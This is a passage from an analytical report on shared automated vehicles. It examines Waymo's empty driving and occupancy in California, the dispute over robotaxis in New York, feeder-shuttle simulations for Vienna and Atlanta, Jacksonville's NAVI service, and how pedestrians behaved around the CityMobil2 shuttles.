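The filings also report passenger-miles, which allow a check on that assumption. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025) explains that this measure multiplies the number of passengers by the distance they travel, so three people on a five-mile ride count as 15 passenger-miles. From December 2023 to December 2025, passenger-miles divided by all miles driven came to about 0.72, so larger parties evidently took slightly shorter rides.

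By either figure, a Waymo car moves fewer people per mile than a private car carrying only its driver. Someone who switches from driving alone to riding alone in a robotaxi therefore adds to traffic. Every 100 miles of passenger travel requires about 185 miles of driving at 54 per cent occupancy, and about 172 at 58 per cent. Drivers who circle for parking also add miles, but rarely that many.

The passenger counts call for some caution because they jump from 1.26 per trip in March 2026 to 1.56 in April. That is too sudden to reflect a change in how people travel, and a change in how Waymo counts passengers seems more likely.

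### Robotaxis against human drivers

Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger. More recent figures vary widely. The share is about a third in New York, while Drivers Union's *Empty Miles* (2026) reports that it rose from 38 per cent in 2019 to 55 per cent in 2024 for Uber drivers in Washington State. That report used tax summaries volunteered by 212 drivers, and the union had an interest in a high figure because it wants a pause on recruiting new drivers.

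Waymo's 42 to 46 per cent is in the middle of this range. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because Drivers Union counts only miles driven with the app on, which leaves out much of the driving between a driver's home and the first or last passenger. Still, automation has not brought the large reduction in empty driving that some people expected. David Zipper, a transport writer quoted in Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* (2026), recalled industry insiders' assurances that such driving would fall to very low levels.

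### Why empty miles persist

Passengers want a car within minutes, so an operator has to keep free cars spread across the whole service area. As the fleet grew, the drive to each pick-up became shorter, as expected when more free cars are spread over an area. But a larger fleet also has more free cars driving around between bookings, which Abdelhalim told Streetsblog SF cancels some of the benefit.

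Demand is also uneven, so some cars have to drive back empty. Abdelhalim suggests that human drivers partly solve this because they start work from homes scattered around the region, whereas Waymo sends its cars out from depots.

Electric cars also have to return to a depot to charge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) notes that Waymo's San Francisco fleet has relied mainly on one depot, in the south-east of its service area. A car that drops off a passenger in the Sunset District, in the west of the city, has to cross town to charge. A fast charge to 80 per cent then takes about an hour. Staff also clean and check the cars at the depot.

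An average Waymo in California probably needs only one depot visit a day to charge. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, a commentary by Abdelhalim, gives a California fleet of 1,429 cars in August 2025 and an average of 46,675 miles per car that year, or 128 miles a day. A car with a 250-mile range can drive 150 miles if it leaves the depot with an 80 per cent charge and returns at 20 per cent. Cars in constant use would need more visits. Afèche and colleagues estimate that a car with the same range runs down in about six hours of continuous driving at 30 to 40 mph, and might need several depot visits a day.

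Better planning could reduce the cost of these trips. In a model by Afèche and colleagues, each neighbourhood has its own battery threshold, below which a free car should return to charge instead of waiting or moving elsewhere. A car near the depot may return with a fairly full battery because the detour is short. In a simulation based on New York taxi records, taking battery charge into account raised profit by at least 10.5 per cent over a policy that ignored it. But the model maximises profit, and the most profitable plan may not have the fewest empty miles. An operator gains from sending a car across town whenever the expected fares exceed the cost of the drive, even though the drive adds to congestion for other road users.

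Parking costs also give operators a reason to keep empty cars moving. Waymo's California cars spent about 3.5 million hours between passengers in 2025. The Eno Center for Transportation commentary estimates that parking for that long at downtown rates would have cost $17 million to $27 million, or about $5 to $8 an hour. Abdelhalim proposes charging commercial robotaxis per mile, which would discourage empty driving, whereas higher parking prices alone could increase it.

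The mileage suggests that the cars stood still for much of their waiting hours, although the commentary describes those hours as cruising. They drove about 30 million empty miles in 2025, an average of less than 9 mph over the waiting hours. If they averaged 15 to 20 mph when moving, they were stationary for roughly half the time.

### The dispute over New York

Waymo has tested cars in New York but does not carry passengers there. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a July 2026 report by a transport research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, concludes that replacing the city's Uber and Lyft cars with robotaxis would increase traffic.

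Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compares Waymo's driving in California with that of app-hailed cars in New York. Waymo's cars drove 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, and New York's drove 0.49. Including the passenger mile, the totals are 1.71 and 1.49, so the report warns that a one-for-one switch to robotaxis could mean 14.8 per cent more driving for the same rides. Empty miles alone would rise by 45 per cent.

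Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, describes a scenario with 2,000 robotaxis in New York. If all their trips were in addition to existing taxi trips, vehicle miles would rise by 293,800 a day. If every robotaxi ride replaced an Uber or Lyft ride, the increase would be about 38,000 by the same ratios. The added mileage therefore depends far more on whether robotaxis replace other taxis than on how efficiently they run.

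A shortage of parking could increase empty miles further. The researchers estimated that Waymo's cars in California are parked for 58 per cent of their waiting time, and that each percentage point drop in that share adds 1.5 per cent to empty miles. This is plausible, because a car parked for 58 per cent of its waiting time drives for the other 42 per cent, so one more percentage point of driving adds about 2.4 per cent to its waiting miles. Those make up about two-thirds of all empty miles. If New York's robotaxis could park for only 25 per cent of their waiting time, the 2,000 cars would drive another 62,000 miles a day.

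The 58 per cent estimate fits the low average speed of empty cars in California, but it is harder to reconcile with Abdelhalim's statement, in the Eno commentary, that public information shows no waiting in designated parking spaces. Both could be true if the cars mostly pulled over at kerbs not meant for parking. An opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites a study in which barring driverless cars from waiting at the kerb increased daily mileage by nearly 60 per cent. Kerb rules may therefore affect mileage as much as dispatch software does.

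Waymo replied that its empty driving in California was decreasing as it used the fleet more efficiently. Empty miles have fallen as a share of all miles, but empty miles per trip have barely changed since the end of 2023. The company also rejected the premise that its vehicles could replace New York's whole taxi fleet. It had just over 3,500 cars nationwide, while New York alone had more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. This is a fair objection to forecasts of gridlock, but the 2,000-car scenario does not assume full replacement.

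Waymo agreed that parking would be difficult in New York and said its cars' ability to wait at the kerb was important for reducing empty miles. It added that it has a commercial reason to keep them low because it owns its vehicles.

More seriously, the report compares two different places. New York is much denser than most of Waymo's California territory, and drivers in a dense city don't have to go far for their next passenger. Some of the gap between 0.71 and 0.49 would probably disappear if Waymo operated in New York. A comparison with Uber and Lyft cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles would have been more informative.

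The researchers have since retracted another part of the report, a comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of New York's for-hire cars. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) carries an editor's note that attributes the retraction to discrepancies in city crash data. The note mentions only the safety analysis, and Open Plans still lists the findings on mileage and parking.

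### Private cars and parking spaces

Waymo's fleet supports one assumption of the simulations, which is how many passengers a driverless car can serve in a day. Its 1,429 cars made 880,643 trips in August 2025, or about 20 per car per day. This is the same rate as in the simulated fleet of 300,000 vehicles for Singapore, although Waymo's rides are shorter.

The simulations also assume that those passengers give up their own cars, but the California filings contain nothing about car ownership. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, said the company wants to get people out of their personal vehicles, but Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymo offered no proof that this was happening.

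YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used email receipts to follow established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. Among 268 people who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025, Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, compared with 13.2 per cent among people who never used Waymo. The new Waymo customers' total ride-hailing trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per half-year, so most of their Waymo rides seem not to have replaced Uber rides they would otherwise have taken.

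This fits better with the scenario in which robotaxis add to New York's taxi traffic than with the one in which they replace it. But the receipts don't show whether the extra rides replaced trips by private car, bus or foot, or were trips that people would not otherwise have made. The sample is small and consists of unusually heavy users. Even they took only about one ride a week, which would not replace a car for many people.

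Most residents of Waymo's cities use it less than that or not at all. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports a 2026 University of Southern California survey in which about 5 per cent of Los Angeles County residents had taken a driverless ride in the past year. About 28 per cent had used ride-hailing apps, and 91 per cent had travelled by private vehicle. Waymo did not yet serve most of the county.

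The service also has not tested the pooled rides on which the smallest Lisbon fleet depends. An average of 1.4 passengers is consistent with most people travelling alone and some with a friend or relative. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026 and found that 24.7 per cent would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but only 16.1 per cent with strangers. People who had already ridden in one were more than four times as likely as others to be comfortable sharing. Experience may make pooling more acceptable, but people open to pooling are also more likely to have tried a driverless car.

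The effect on parking is too small to measure so far. At an average moment in 2025, about 400 of Waymo's California cars were between passengers. If 58 per cent of them were parked, they took up about 230 spaces across the state, in addition to the land the depots use. But SAVs may also replace private cars, at a rate of ten each in the most optimistic estimate Choi and Lee cite. At that rate, the whole fleet would have removed about 14,000 cars, less than 0.05 per cent of those registered in California.

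## Automated shuttles as links to stations: Vienna, Atlanta and Jacksonville

Unlike Waymo's cars, which take passengers all the way to their destination, a feeder service takes them only to or from a station, and they travel the rest of the way by train or bus. If people who now drive the whole way use it, one short SAV ride replaces a long car journey, which would offset a good deal of empty driving.

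### Why the last mile matters so much

People dislike walking to a station and waiting there more than riding the train. Transport planners express this as a multiplier, the number of minutes of riding that feel as burdensome as one minute of walking or waiting, and they usually set it at two. Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral (2026), in *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway*, pooled 2,872 estimates from 606 studies in 52 countries and concluded that two is too high. Their results support 1.75 if planners rely on people's actual choices and 1.5 if they rely on surveys about hypothetical trips.

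With a multiplier of 1.75, the burden of the last mile in minutes is

burden = riding time + 1.75 × (walking time + waiting time)

A ten-minute walk of about 800 m therefore feels like 17.5 minutes of riding. A shuttle that covers the distance in 3 minutes after a 4-minute wait feels like 10. If the wait is longer than about 8 minutes, walking is better even when the shuttle is free. In a pedestrian zone where vehicles must keep to walking pace, the ride itself takes ten minutes, so the wait would have to be under about 4 minutes for the shuttle to be better than walking.

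### What Dutch travellers said they would choose

Yap, Correia and van Arem (2016), in *Preferences of travellers for using automated vehicles as last mile public transport*, surveyed 761 people in the Netherlands about a trip to a destination 20 to 40 km from home. Respondents could drive the whole way or take the train, in first or second class. From the station they could continue by bus, tram or metro, by bicycle, or in an automated vehicle. One version of the vehicle always drove itself, while the other drove itself only when empty and the traveller drove it the rest of the time. Each person made six choices between options with different times and prices, which gave 4,566 choices in all.

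The researchers then estimated how attractive each option was on average, with driving the whole way set at zero. Among the second-class options, a bicycle after the train scored -1.33, public transport -1.51 and the self-driving vehicle -1.84. Among the first-class options, the automated vehicle scored -5.90 if the traveller drove it and -6.17 if it drove itself, both better than the bicycle at -7.23 and public transport at -8.32. Yap and colleagues concluded that automated vehicles had the most potential among first-class passengers.

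Price may explain much of that difference. In the survey, the self-driving ride cost €0 to €3 for people who chose first class and €2 to €5 for those who chose second, and the scores include the effect of the average fare.

Respondents also disliked time spent in the self-driving vehicle, finding a minute in it about twice as burdensome as a minute on a bus, tram or metro, and slightly worse than a minute of cycling. They would have paid about €2 to shorten the ride by ten minutes, but only about €0.80 if they were driving the same vehicle themselves. This contradicts the common assumption that people mind travel time less when they don't have to drive, which Spieser and colleagues used for Singapore.

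Sharing with strangers mattered only about as much as two extra minutes of riding, although the survey specified that sharing would never cause a detour. Trust mattered far more, with the model's estimated gap between the most and least trusting respondents equivalent to over half an hour in the vehicle. None of the respondents could have used such a service, so these preferences may change with experience.

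A simulation of Vienna suggests that automated vehicles would replace walking over the short distances around a station. Yap and colleagues expected otherwise, so they left walking out of the options in their study.

### Vienna: which trips the vehicles replaced

In *Introducing shared, electric, autonomous vehicles (SAEVs) in sub-urban zones*, Peer, Müller and colleagues (2024) simulated SAVs in 16 zones on the edge of Vienna. Each zone had low-density housing, infrequent buses and at least one rail or underground station where trains ran more often than every 20 minutes in the rush hour. Four-seat vehicles picked people up at the door within ten minutes. The simulation kept the vehicles inside their zone so that they would serve as links to the station rather than as taxis to the city centre.

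The researchers simulated one in eight of the region's 2.3 million residents. Each simulated resident repeated the same day's travel about 250 times, trying other routes and modes, until their choices settled. The fleet had either 1,118 or 2,338 vehicles, and rides were free or cost 10 or 30 cents a minute. Scaled up to the full population, the fleets would have about 8,900 and 18,700 vehicles, compared with 4,800 taxis in all of Vienna.

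The table shows the scenarios with the least and most use of SAVs at current car costs, and one in which fuel costs double and owning a car costs 25 per cent more. The middle rows show the share of each mode's trips that switched to SAVs.

| | Small fleet, 30 cents a minute | Large fleet, free | Large fleet, free, dearer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all residents' trips using an SAV | 12% | 21% | 24% |
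| Car trips that switched | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Public transport trips that switched, wholly or partly | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Walking and cycling trips that switched | 23% | 35% | 36% |
| SAV trips that included public transport | 20% | 32% | 35% |
| SAV distance driven empty | 34% | 27% | 27% |
| Fewer private cars in use, per SAV | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Residents already made many more trips by public transport than by car, so the switching rates make the share of SAV passengers who came from cars look larger than it was. At current car costs, fewer than one in five SAV trips replaced a car trip. About 40 per cent replaced walking or cycling, and the rest replaced public transport trips. Even with higher car costs, only about a quarter of SAV trips replaced car trips.

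Most SAV trips began and ended inside the zone rather than connecting to a train. Many were short trips that people had previously walked or cycled. Free rides raised the share of trips that connected to public transport, but they also drew more people away from walking and cycling.

The table overstates the loss to public transport, because someone who used to take a bus to the train and now takes an SAV to the same train counts as having switched. The distance residents travelled by public transport rose by between 0.4 and 2 per cent. The SAVs therefore worked as feeders for some people, and the longer rail journeys they made possible added more distance than public transport lost from other trips.

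Drivers had good reason to keep driving, since those who gave up the car for the day and used a free SAV from the large fleet travelled for an average of 78 minutes a day instead of 41. Much of the increase came from the trains, walking and cycling that replaced the rest of their driving.

Peer and colleagues may have overestimated how many private cars each SAV would replace, even though their figure is well below the ten per SAV in the most optimistic estimates. They counted the cars that residents stopped using on the simulated day, and charged people the costs of owning a car only on days when they drove it. Leaving the car at home therefore saves €13.50 in the model, but a real owner would save almost none of that without selling the car. They also assumed that people find an hour in an SAV 25 per cent less burdensome than an hour of driving, whereas the Dutch respondents disliked riding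 in an SAV more than driving. If the Dutch responses are closer to how people would actually feel, fewer drivers would switch than the model predicts.

The service did help people who lacked good alternatives. In the same two scenarios at present car costs, 48 to 52 per cent of SAV users had access to a car, compared with 61 per cent of all residents, and users more often lived in the less urban parts of the zones. A city might consider this reason enough to run a feeder, though it is a separate benefit from reducing car traffic.

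Confining the vehicles to small zones also has a drawback. Peer and colleagues cite a simulation of Berlin by Kaddoura and colleagues in which a small service area and low prices mainly attracted people who had walked or cycled, while a larger area attracted more drivers. But a vehicle that may drive anywhere can also carry people past the station instead of connecting them to transit.

### How a feeder can become a competitor

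In *Developing a Dynamic Mobility Model for Backcasting Applications*, SAVs compete with rail for whole journeys. As rail loses passengers, the operator cuts the number of trains to match:

F = G/(C × u)

F is trains per hour, G is rail passengers per hour, C is the capacity of a train, and u is the share of that capacity the operator aims to fill. People who arrive at random wait 30/F minutes on average. If a fifth of the passengers stop using the line, F also falls by a fifth. On a metro line with 20 trains an hour, the average wait grows from 1.5 to 1.9 minutes, which few people would notice. On a suburban line with three trains an hour, it grows from 10 to 12.5 minutes. If each minute of waiting feels like 1.75 minutes of riding, the extra wait feels like more than four minutes of riding, and some of the remaining passengers may leave too. The lines most at risk are therefore in the low-density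 suburbs where feeders are supposed to be most useful.

Meanwhile, SAV fares fall because the vehicles are busier. The researchers also assumed that connected SAVs can follow one another more closely, which increases road capacity. A third of the travellers in the model have no car and can use only rail or SAVs, so any who stay with rail get a worse service.

The model cannot show whether feeders would prevent this, because nobody in it can combine an SAV with a train. It also omits buses and walking, so rail can only lose passengers to SAVs. The result also depends heavily on price. When SAVs cost as much as conventional taxis, hardly anyone used them, and the researchers cut the fare per kilometre to a third.

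A transit agency that runs its own feeder can keep the vehicles near the station, as in the Vienna simulation, and let passengers transfer to the train without paying again, as Atlanta's agency did in an on-demand pilot.

### Atlanta: what automation adds to an on-demand shuttle

The Metropolitan Atlanta Rapid Transit Authority (MARTA) ran that pilot, MARTA Reach, for six months in 2022. Human drivers picked people up at designated stops and took them to a station or directly to another stop in the same zone. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (Lu, Santanam and colleagues, 2026) used the pilot's records to simulate the same service with SAVs.

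The researchers chose the pilot's busiest day, 31 August 2022, and its two busiest zones: Belvedere, where four shuttles had made 39 trips, and West Atlanta, where six had made 82. They tried fleets of three to five vehicles in Belvedere and five to seven in West Atlanta, and then doubled and tripled the number of trips.

Automation changed two things in the simulation. An SAV responded to a request immediately, whereas the pilot's drivers took 43 seconds on average when parked. Half responded within 18 seconds, but a few took minutes. An SAV could also change its route between stops, which MARTA's drivers could not do because safety rules barred them from handling requests while driving. A driver who had just passed a new passenger therefore had to continue to the next stop before turning back.

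The table shows the fleet's empty driving over the day, with the same number of vehicles as in the pilot.

| | Human drivers | SAVs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belvedere, actual demand | 132 km | 125 km | -6% |
| Belvedere, triple demand | 334 km | 253 km | -24% |
| West Atlanta, actual demand | 285 km | 211 km | -26% |
| West Atlanta, triple demand | 629 km | 486 km | -23% |

SAVs cut empty driving by 2 to 30 per cent across all fleet sizes and levels of demand. At actual demand, they drove about 3.2 km empty per trip in Belvedere and 2.6 km in West Atlanta. Waymo's cars in California drive about 4.5 km empty per trip, over a much larger area.

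Waiting times improved less, and journey times hardly changed. With human drivers, passengers waited 7 to 10 minutes on average in Belvedere and 6 to 8 in West Atlanta. SAVs shortened these waits only modestly, so many passengers would still have waited about as long as it takes to walk 500 m or more.

The small number of trips makes the results erratic. The researchers also tested SAVs that waited for requests at the day's most popular pick-up points, chosen with full knowledge of that day's trips. Waiting there should have reduced empty driving further, and in Belvedere, at actual demand, it did, or at least did not increase it. In West Atlanta it increased empty driving from 211 to 272 km with six vehicles. With seven, these SAVs drove farther empty than the human drivers did.

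Much of the benefit might be available without automation. The human drivers were at a disadvantage because they had to acknowledge new requests on a screen. If the dispatch software updated their directions without requiring a response, they could follow the new route as well as a computer could.

Lu and colleagues assumed no saving on labour either, because operators of automated services often keep an attendant on board and employ remote staff to monitor the vehicles. At $35 to $50 per shuttle-hour, the cost per passenger at actual demand was $32 to $76 in Belvedere and $26 to $51 in West Atlanta, compared with a fare of $2.50. Tripling demand reduced the cost to between $8 and $27, so attracting passengers would lower the cost per passenger far more than automating the vehicles.

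The simulation cannot show whether SAVs would attract them, or whether passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or taken a bus, because it used a fixed list of trips.

### Jacksonville: a service in daily use

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA) in Florida opened its Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation service, NAVI, on 30 June 2025. Its 14 electric Ford vans have up to nine seats each and follow a fixed 3.5-mile (5.6 km) route with 12 stops, mostly along Bay Street in the city centre. Bay Street is an ordinary road rather than a pedestrianised area. An attendant sits behind the wheel at all times.

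According to METRO Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026), NAVI carried just over 15,200 passengers in its first year and drove more than 61,000 miles (98,000 km) in automated mode. That is one passenger for every four miles:

15,200 / 61,000 ≈ 0.25 passengers per mile

On average, a nine-seat van picked up fewer than one passenger for every 3.5 miles it drove, the length of the route. The four-seat SAVs in the Vienna simulation picked up about twice as many passengers per mile.

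NAVI carried an average of 76 passengers a day up to the end of October, compared with the 280 JTA had projected, according to News4JAX's *If council member succeeds in pulling funding* (2025). Total ridership for those months was about 6,400, which implies about 84 days of service, so NAVI probably ran only on weekdays. If it ran about 250 days in its first year, the average for that year was roughly 60 passengers a day, just over a fifth of the projection.

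Action News Jax's *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (2026) reports 8,242 passengers from June to December 2025 and about 15 per cent fewer from January to June 2026. Fares do not explain the decline, because the service was free throughout the second period but only for part of the first. It was free until the end of September, and News4JAX's *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* (2026) reports that JTA made it free again from 15 December.

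Even these totals may be inflated. *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* (Wilson, 2026) reports that local journalists accused JTA of paying employees to spend hours riding the vans. JTA denied inflating the figures and said the employees were there to help passengers get used to the service. Florida's attorney general has since demanded documents, including NAVI's ridership statements.

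NAVI cost $65 million to set up. If ridership stayed at its first-year level for ten years, that would be about $430 per passenger before operating costs. JTA could argue that this was the first phase of a larger network, and that more passengers would share the fixed costs as it grew. METRO Magazine describes plans to introduce purpose-built shuttles from 2027. Later phases would have converted the Skyway, the city's driverless monorail, for automated vehicles and extended the service into surrounding neighbourhoods.

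So far NAVI is mainly a short downtown bus line. The published totals count passengers but not transfers, so they don't show how many people used it to reach another bus or the Skyway. Even if every passenger transferred, the total would be only about 60 people a day. Jacksonville covers 747 square miles, and most residents live too far from Bay Street to use the vans as a link to transit.

JTA reported no safety incidents caused by the automated driving system in the first year. This is mildly encouraging, but 61,000 miles is too few to reveal much about rare events such as collisions with pedestrians. An attendant could also take over, so it is hard to know how the vans would have performed alone.

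Other cities have kept staff on board too. By the end of 2023, Berlin, Bern and Vienna had added automated buses to their public transport, but according to Peer and colleagues, most such buses still ran slowly and under direct human supervision. Until agencies can remove the attendant, a nine-seat van needs as many staff on board as a full-sized bus.

Jax Today's *JTA* (2026) reported in August that the Jacksonville Transportation Authority would re-examine its plans for automated transit after a second year of revenue shortfalls and rising costs. In September the authority announced $39 million in cuts, including the suspension of NAVI and the Skyway. NAVI will pause on 1 January, according to a News4JAX report quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026).

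## CityMobil2 in La Rochelle, Trikala and Lausanne: how people moved around driverless shuttles

CityMobil2, an EU-funded research project, ran driverless shuttles in seven European cities between 2014 and 2016. Unlike Jacksonville's vans, which stay on an ordinary road, the shuttles ran in places where many people were on foot, including a university campus, a seaside promenade and two busy town centres. Most research on shuttle trials has dealt with passengers, but CityMobil2 also studied the people outside the vehicles.

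### The shuttles and their routes

CityMobil2's *Final Report Summary* describes two fleets of six electric shuttles, each with room for ten passengers. The shuttles had no steering wheel or driver's seat and usually travelled at about 10 km/h. A trained operator rode along and sometimes had to make an emergency stop. Polis, a network of European cities and regions, says the project's shuttles travelled more than 25,000 km and carried more than 60,000 passengers in total.

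In La Rochelle, on the west coast of France, the shuttles ran from November 2014 to April 2015 through a centre full of restaurants and tourist attractions. Most of the 1.7 km route was a wide space that the shuttles shared with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The route also included a narrow one-way street and a one-way bridge.

In Trikala, Greece, the shuttles ran from September 2015 to February 2016. Most of the 2.5 km route was a marked lane beside other traffic, though one stretch crossed an area shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The lane was "dedicated" in the project's terms, meaning that shuttles had priority but people could still cross it or move along it. The shuttles also had priority at every intersection and did not have to obey traffic lights.

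The Lausanne trial took place on the campus of EPFL, a technical university, which is mostly pedestrianised and has little motor traffic.

### What the cameras recorded

One of the shuttles in La Rochelle, and later in Trikala, carried three cameras that took two or three pictures a second. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed all the footage, 10 hours 45 minutes from La Rochelle and 12 hours 33 minutes from Trikala, in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (2019).

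The researchers counted an interaction whenever someone entered the shuttle's path within 5 m of it (judged by eye), or stopped or changed course because of it. Three specialists watched the first two videos from each city separately, then compared notes and agreed on a set of categories. Two coders worked through the rest, and a third checked their work.

The coders found 633 interactions and kept the 516 that fitted their categories. The rest included cars blocking the route, people walking up to talk to the operator, and stops the shuttle made for no apparent reason.

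| | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the shuttle | 125 (46%) | 61 (25%) |
| Passed alongside it | 85 (31%) | 140 (57%) |
| Changed path | 36 (13%) | 27 (11%) |
| Stopped to let it go first | 22 (8%) | 15 (6%) |
| Deliberately tested it | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 271 | 245 |
| Interactions per hour of footage | 22 | 23 |

La Rochelle and Trikala had almost the same number of interactions with the shuttles per hour, but the kinds of interaction differed. In Trikala, people often had to cross the shuttle's lane to reach their destination, whereas in La Rochelle they could walk or ride beside it. In both cities, about four-fifths of the interactions were crossings or passings, in which people mostly carried on as before.

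In only five cases did someone test the shuttle. In Trikala, two middle-aged men jumped out in front of it on separate occasions to see whether it would stop, and a teenage girl stuck out her leg. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and a middle-aged man tested it while apparently communicating with the operator. The low number is reassuring, but at one test every five hours, a service that ran all day would be tested repeatedly.

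### Narrow streets, zebra crossings and cyclists

To find out what influenced people's behaviour, Madigan and colleagues compared how often each behaviour occurred with how often they would expect it if location made no difference. On narrow stretches in Trikala, people passed alongside the shuttle in 16 of 21 interactions, compared with an expected 7 or so. On narrow stretches in La Rochelle, they did so 56 times, compared with an expected 45. People crossed in front of the shuttle less often than expected on these stretches.

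People came closest to the side of the shuttle where there was least room. On wider stretches, they more often changed course to give it space. Cyclists passed close by more than anyone else, 48 times in Trikala, where 26 were expected, and 37 times in La Rochelle, where 28 were expected. Emergency braking gives little protection to a cyclist who wobbles into the shuttle's side.

In Trikala, people crossed in front of the shuttle more often at zebra crossings. But they also stopped there to let it go first nine times, compared with an expected three, even though they had priority. Madigan and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the shuttle would follow the rules.

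In La Rochelle, people who looked over 55 stopped for the shuttle more often than expected and passed close to it less often. Children were the most likely to pass close by, but the coders saw only six. There was no significant effect of age in Trikala.

The evidence on sex is weaker. Women changed course more often than expected in La Rochelle and stopped more often in Trikala, but both results were at the edge of statistical significance. They came from a set of 24 tests on age, sex and group size, of which one or two should look significant by chance. Men accounted for 62 to 70 per cent of the interactions, but the study did not count people who passed without interacting, so men may have been bolder or there may have been more of them on the street.

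### Fourteen near misses

The coders classed 14 interactions as near misses, nine in Trikala and five in La Rochelle. Madigan and colleagues reported a rate of roughly one every three hours of driving, but 14 in 23 hours of footage is about one every 100 minutes.

They then used software to estimate the time to collision, which is how long it would take the shuttle to hit the person if nothing changed. Their figures match the simple formula

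t = D/v

where D is the distance to the person and v the shuttle's speed. A cyclist who crossed 2.81 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 3.27 m/s (12 km/h) was therefore 0.86 seconds from a collision. In ten of the 14 cases, the time was less than a second.

If we assume the same half-second delay and 3 m/s² braking as in the earlier stopping-distance calculations, the shuttle could not have stopped in time in any of those ten cases. It would probably have hit a person who tripped in front of it, even at a speed most people would consider harmless.

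The measurements are rough because the shuttle moved a metre or more between pictures. Four of the nine distances in Trikala are exactly 2.23 m, which suggests that the software could not measure anything closer. But before the software measured the events, the coders had already picked out every one with a time to collision of a second or less, so their judgement of what was dangerous seems sound.

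Five of Trikala's nine near misses happened at pedestrian crossings, three at the same corner and two at a crossing where the shuttle did not seem to stop completely. In La Rochelle, the danger came more from people who were relaxing or had not noticed the shuttle. In one case, several groups were walking with their backs to it near the seafront cafés, and a woman with a pram took longer than the others to get out of the way.

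The shuttles' average speed varied between 7 and 14 km/h along the routes in La Rochelle and Trikala. Pedestrians were spread about evenly along the route in Trikala but concentrated towards one end in La Rochelle. An operator could slow the shuttle on a crowded section, but would also need to slow it at individual corners and crossings.

### Did a separate lane make people safer?

People said they would feel safer around a shuttle that had its own marked lane. *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (Merat, Louw and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 664 pedestrians and cyclists (vulnerable road users, or VRUs), 315 of them in Trikala, 204 in La Rochelle and 145 in Lausanne. Respondents looked at two photographs of a shuttle near pedestrians in La Rochelle, one edited to show lane markings, and rated how safe they would feel compared with meeting an ordinary vehicle. The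 average score was 1.80 without markings and 2.03 with them.

The markings made the most difference to people in Lausanne and the least in Trikala, the only city of the three where the shuttle had its own lane for most of the route. People with experience of such a lane may have had a more realistic idea of its benefits. Merat and colleagues suggest that Trikala's respondents felt less safe because they also had to deal with intersections and ordinary traffic.

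Lane markings also affected whether people thought they had priority over the shuttle. About two-thirds of CityMobil2 respondents thought they did where no lane was marked, compared with about one-third where one was. Respondents in Trikala were more divided than those in the other cities about who had priority when a lane was marked.

The video does not show that Trikala's lane prevented dangerous encounters. Trikala had 0.7 near misses per hour of footage and La Rochelle had 0.5. There were too few near misses to conclude that the lane made things worse, and the towns differed in many other ways, including traffic, layout and season. But the location of Trikala's near misses suggests a limit to what a lane can do. The lane separates people from the shuttle along most of the route, but they still have to cross it somewhere, and a shuttle that ignores traffic lights makes those crossings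 harder to judge.

A lane also takes up space. Madigan and colleagues write that much of Trikala's lane previously held 800 parking spaces, while Merat and colleagues describe it as a former bus lane. If Madigan and colleagues are right, space freed from parking went to shuttles rather than to pedestrians. In a pedestrian zone, a shuttle lane would turn some of the space back into road.

CityMobil2 proposed that shuttles operate only in dedicated lanes or in lanes fully segregated by physical barriers. Most local stakeholders it surveyed in La Rochelle, Lausanne and Trikala also preferred to keep the shuttles separate.

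### What people wanted the shuttle to tell them

Merat and colleagues also asked how important it was for the shuttle to communicate five things. Without lane markings, the average ratings out of five were 4.00 for whether it was turning, 3.99 for stopping, 3.93 for whether it had detected the respondent, 3.88 for whether it was about to start moving and 3.64 for its speed. No message was rated clearly above the rest in these averages, although the paper's summary calls detection the most important. Speed was rated lowest, probably because people could see that the shuttle was slow.

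Most people preferred lights and beeps to written or spoken words, but they disagreed on which to use. In La Rochelle and Trikala, they preferred a light to show that the shuttle was turning, and a sound to show that it had seen them or was about to move. In Lausanne, they preferred a light to show that it had seen them as well as to show that it was turning. A manufacturer could not have based one standard set of signals on these answers, and would still have had to test whether people noticed and understood any signals it chose, as researchers later did with a pod in Sydney.

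The shuttle's design caused some problems. In *What information do cyclists and pedestrians want* (Merat, 2016), focus group members said they found it hard to tell which way the vehicle would travel. They also said that its lack of engine noise made it hard to locate, especially for people with impaired vision. Lights would not help those people, which is a reason to use sound for at least the most urgent messages.

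### Stand-offs on a promenade in Sardinia

CityMobil2's first trial took place in July and August 2014 at Torregrande, a seaside resort near Oristano in Sardinia. The shuttles shared a promenade otherwise reserved for pedestrians and cyclists. Merat and colleagues report that a shuttle and a person sometimes stopped in front of each other, and neither gave way.

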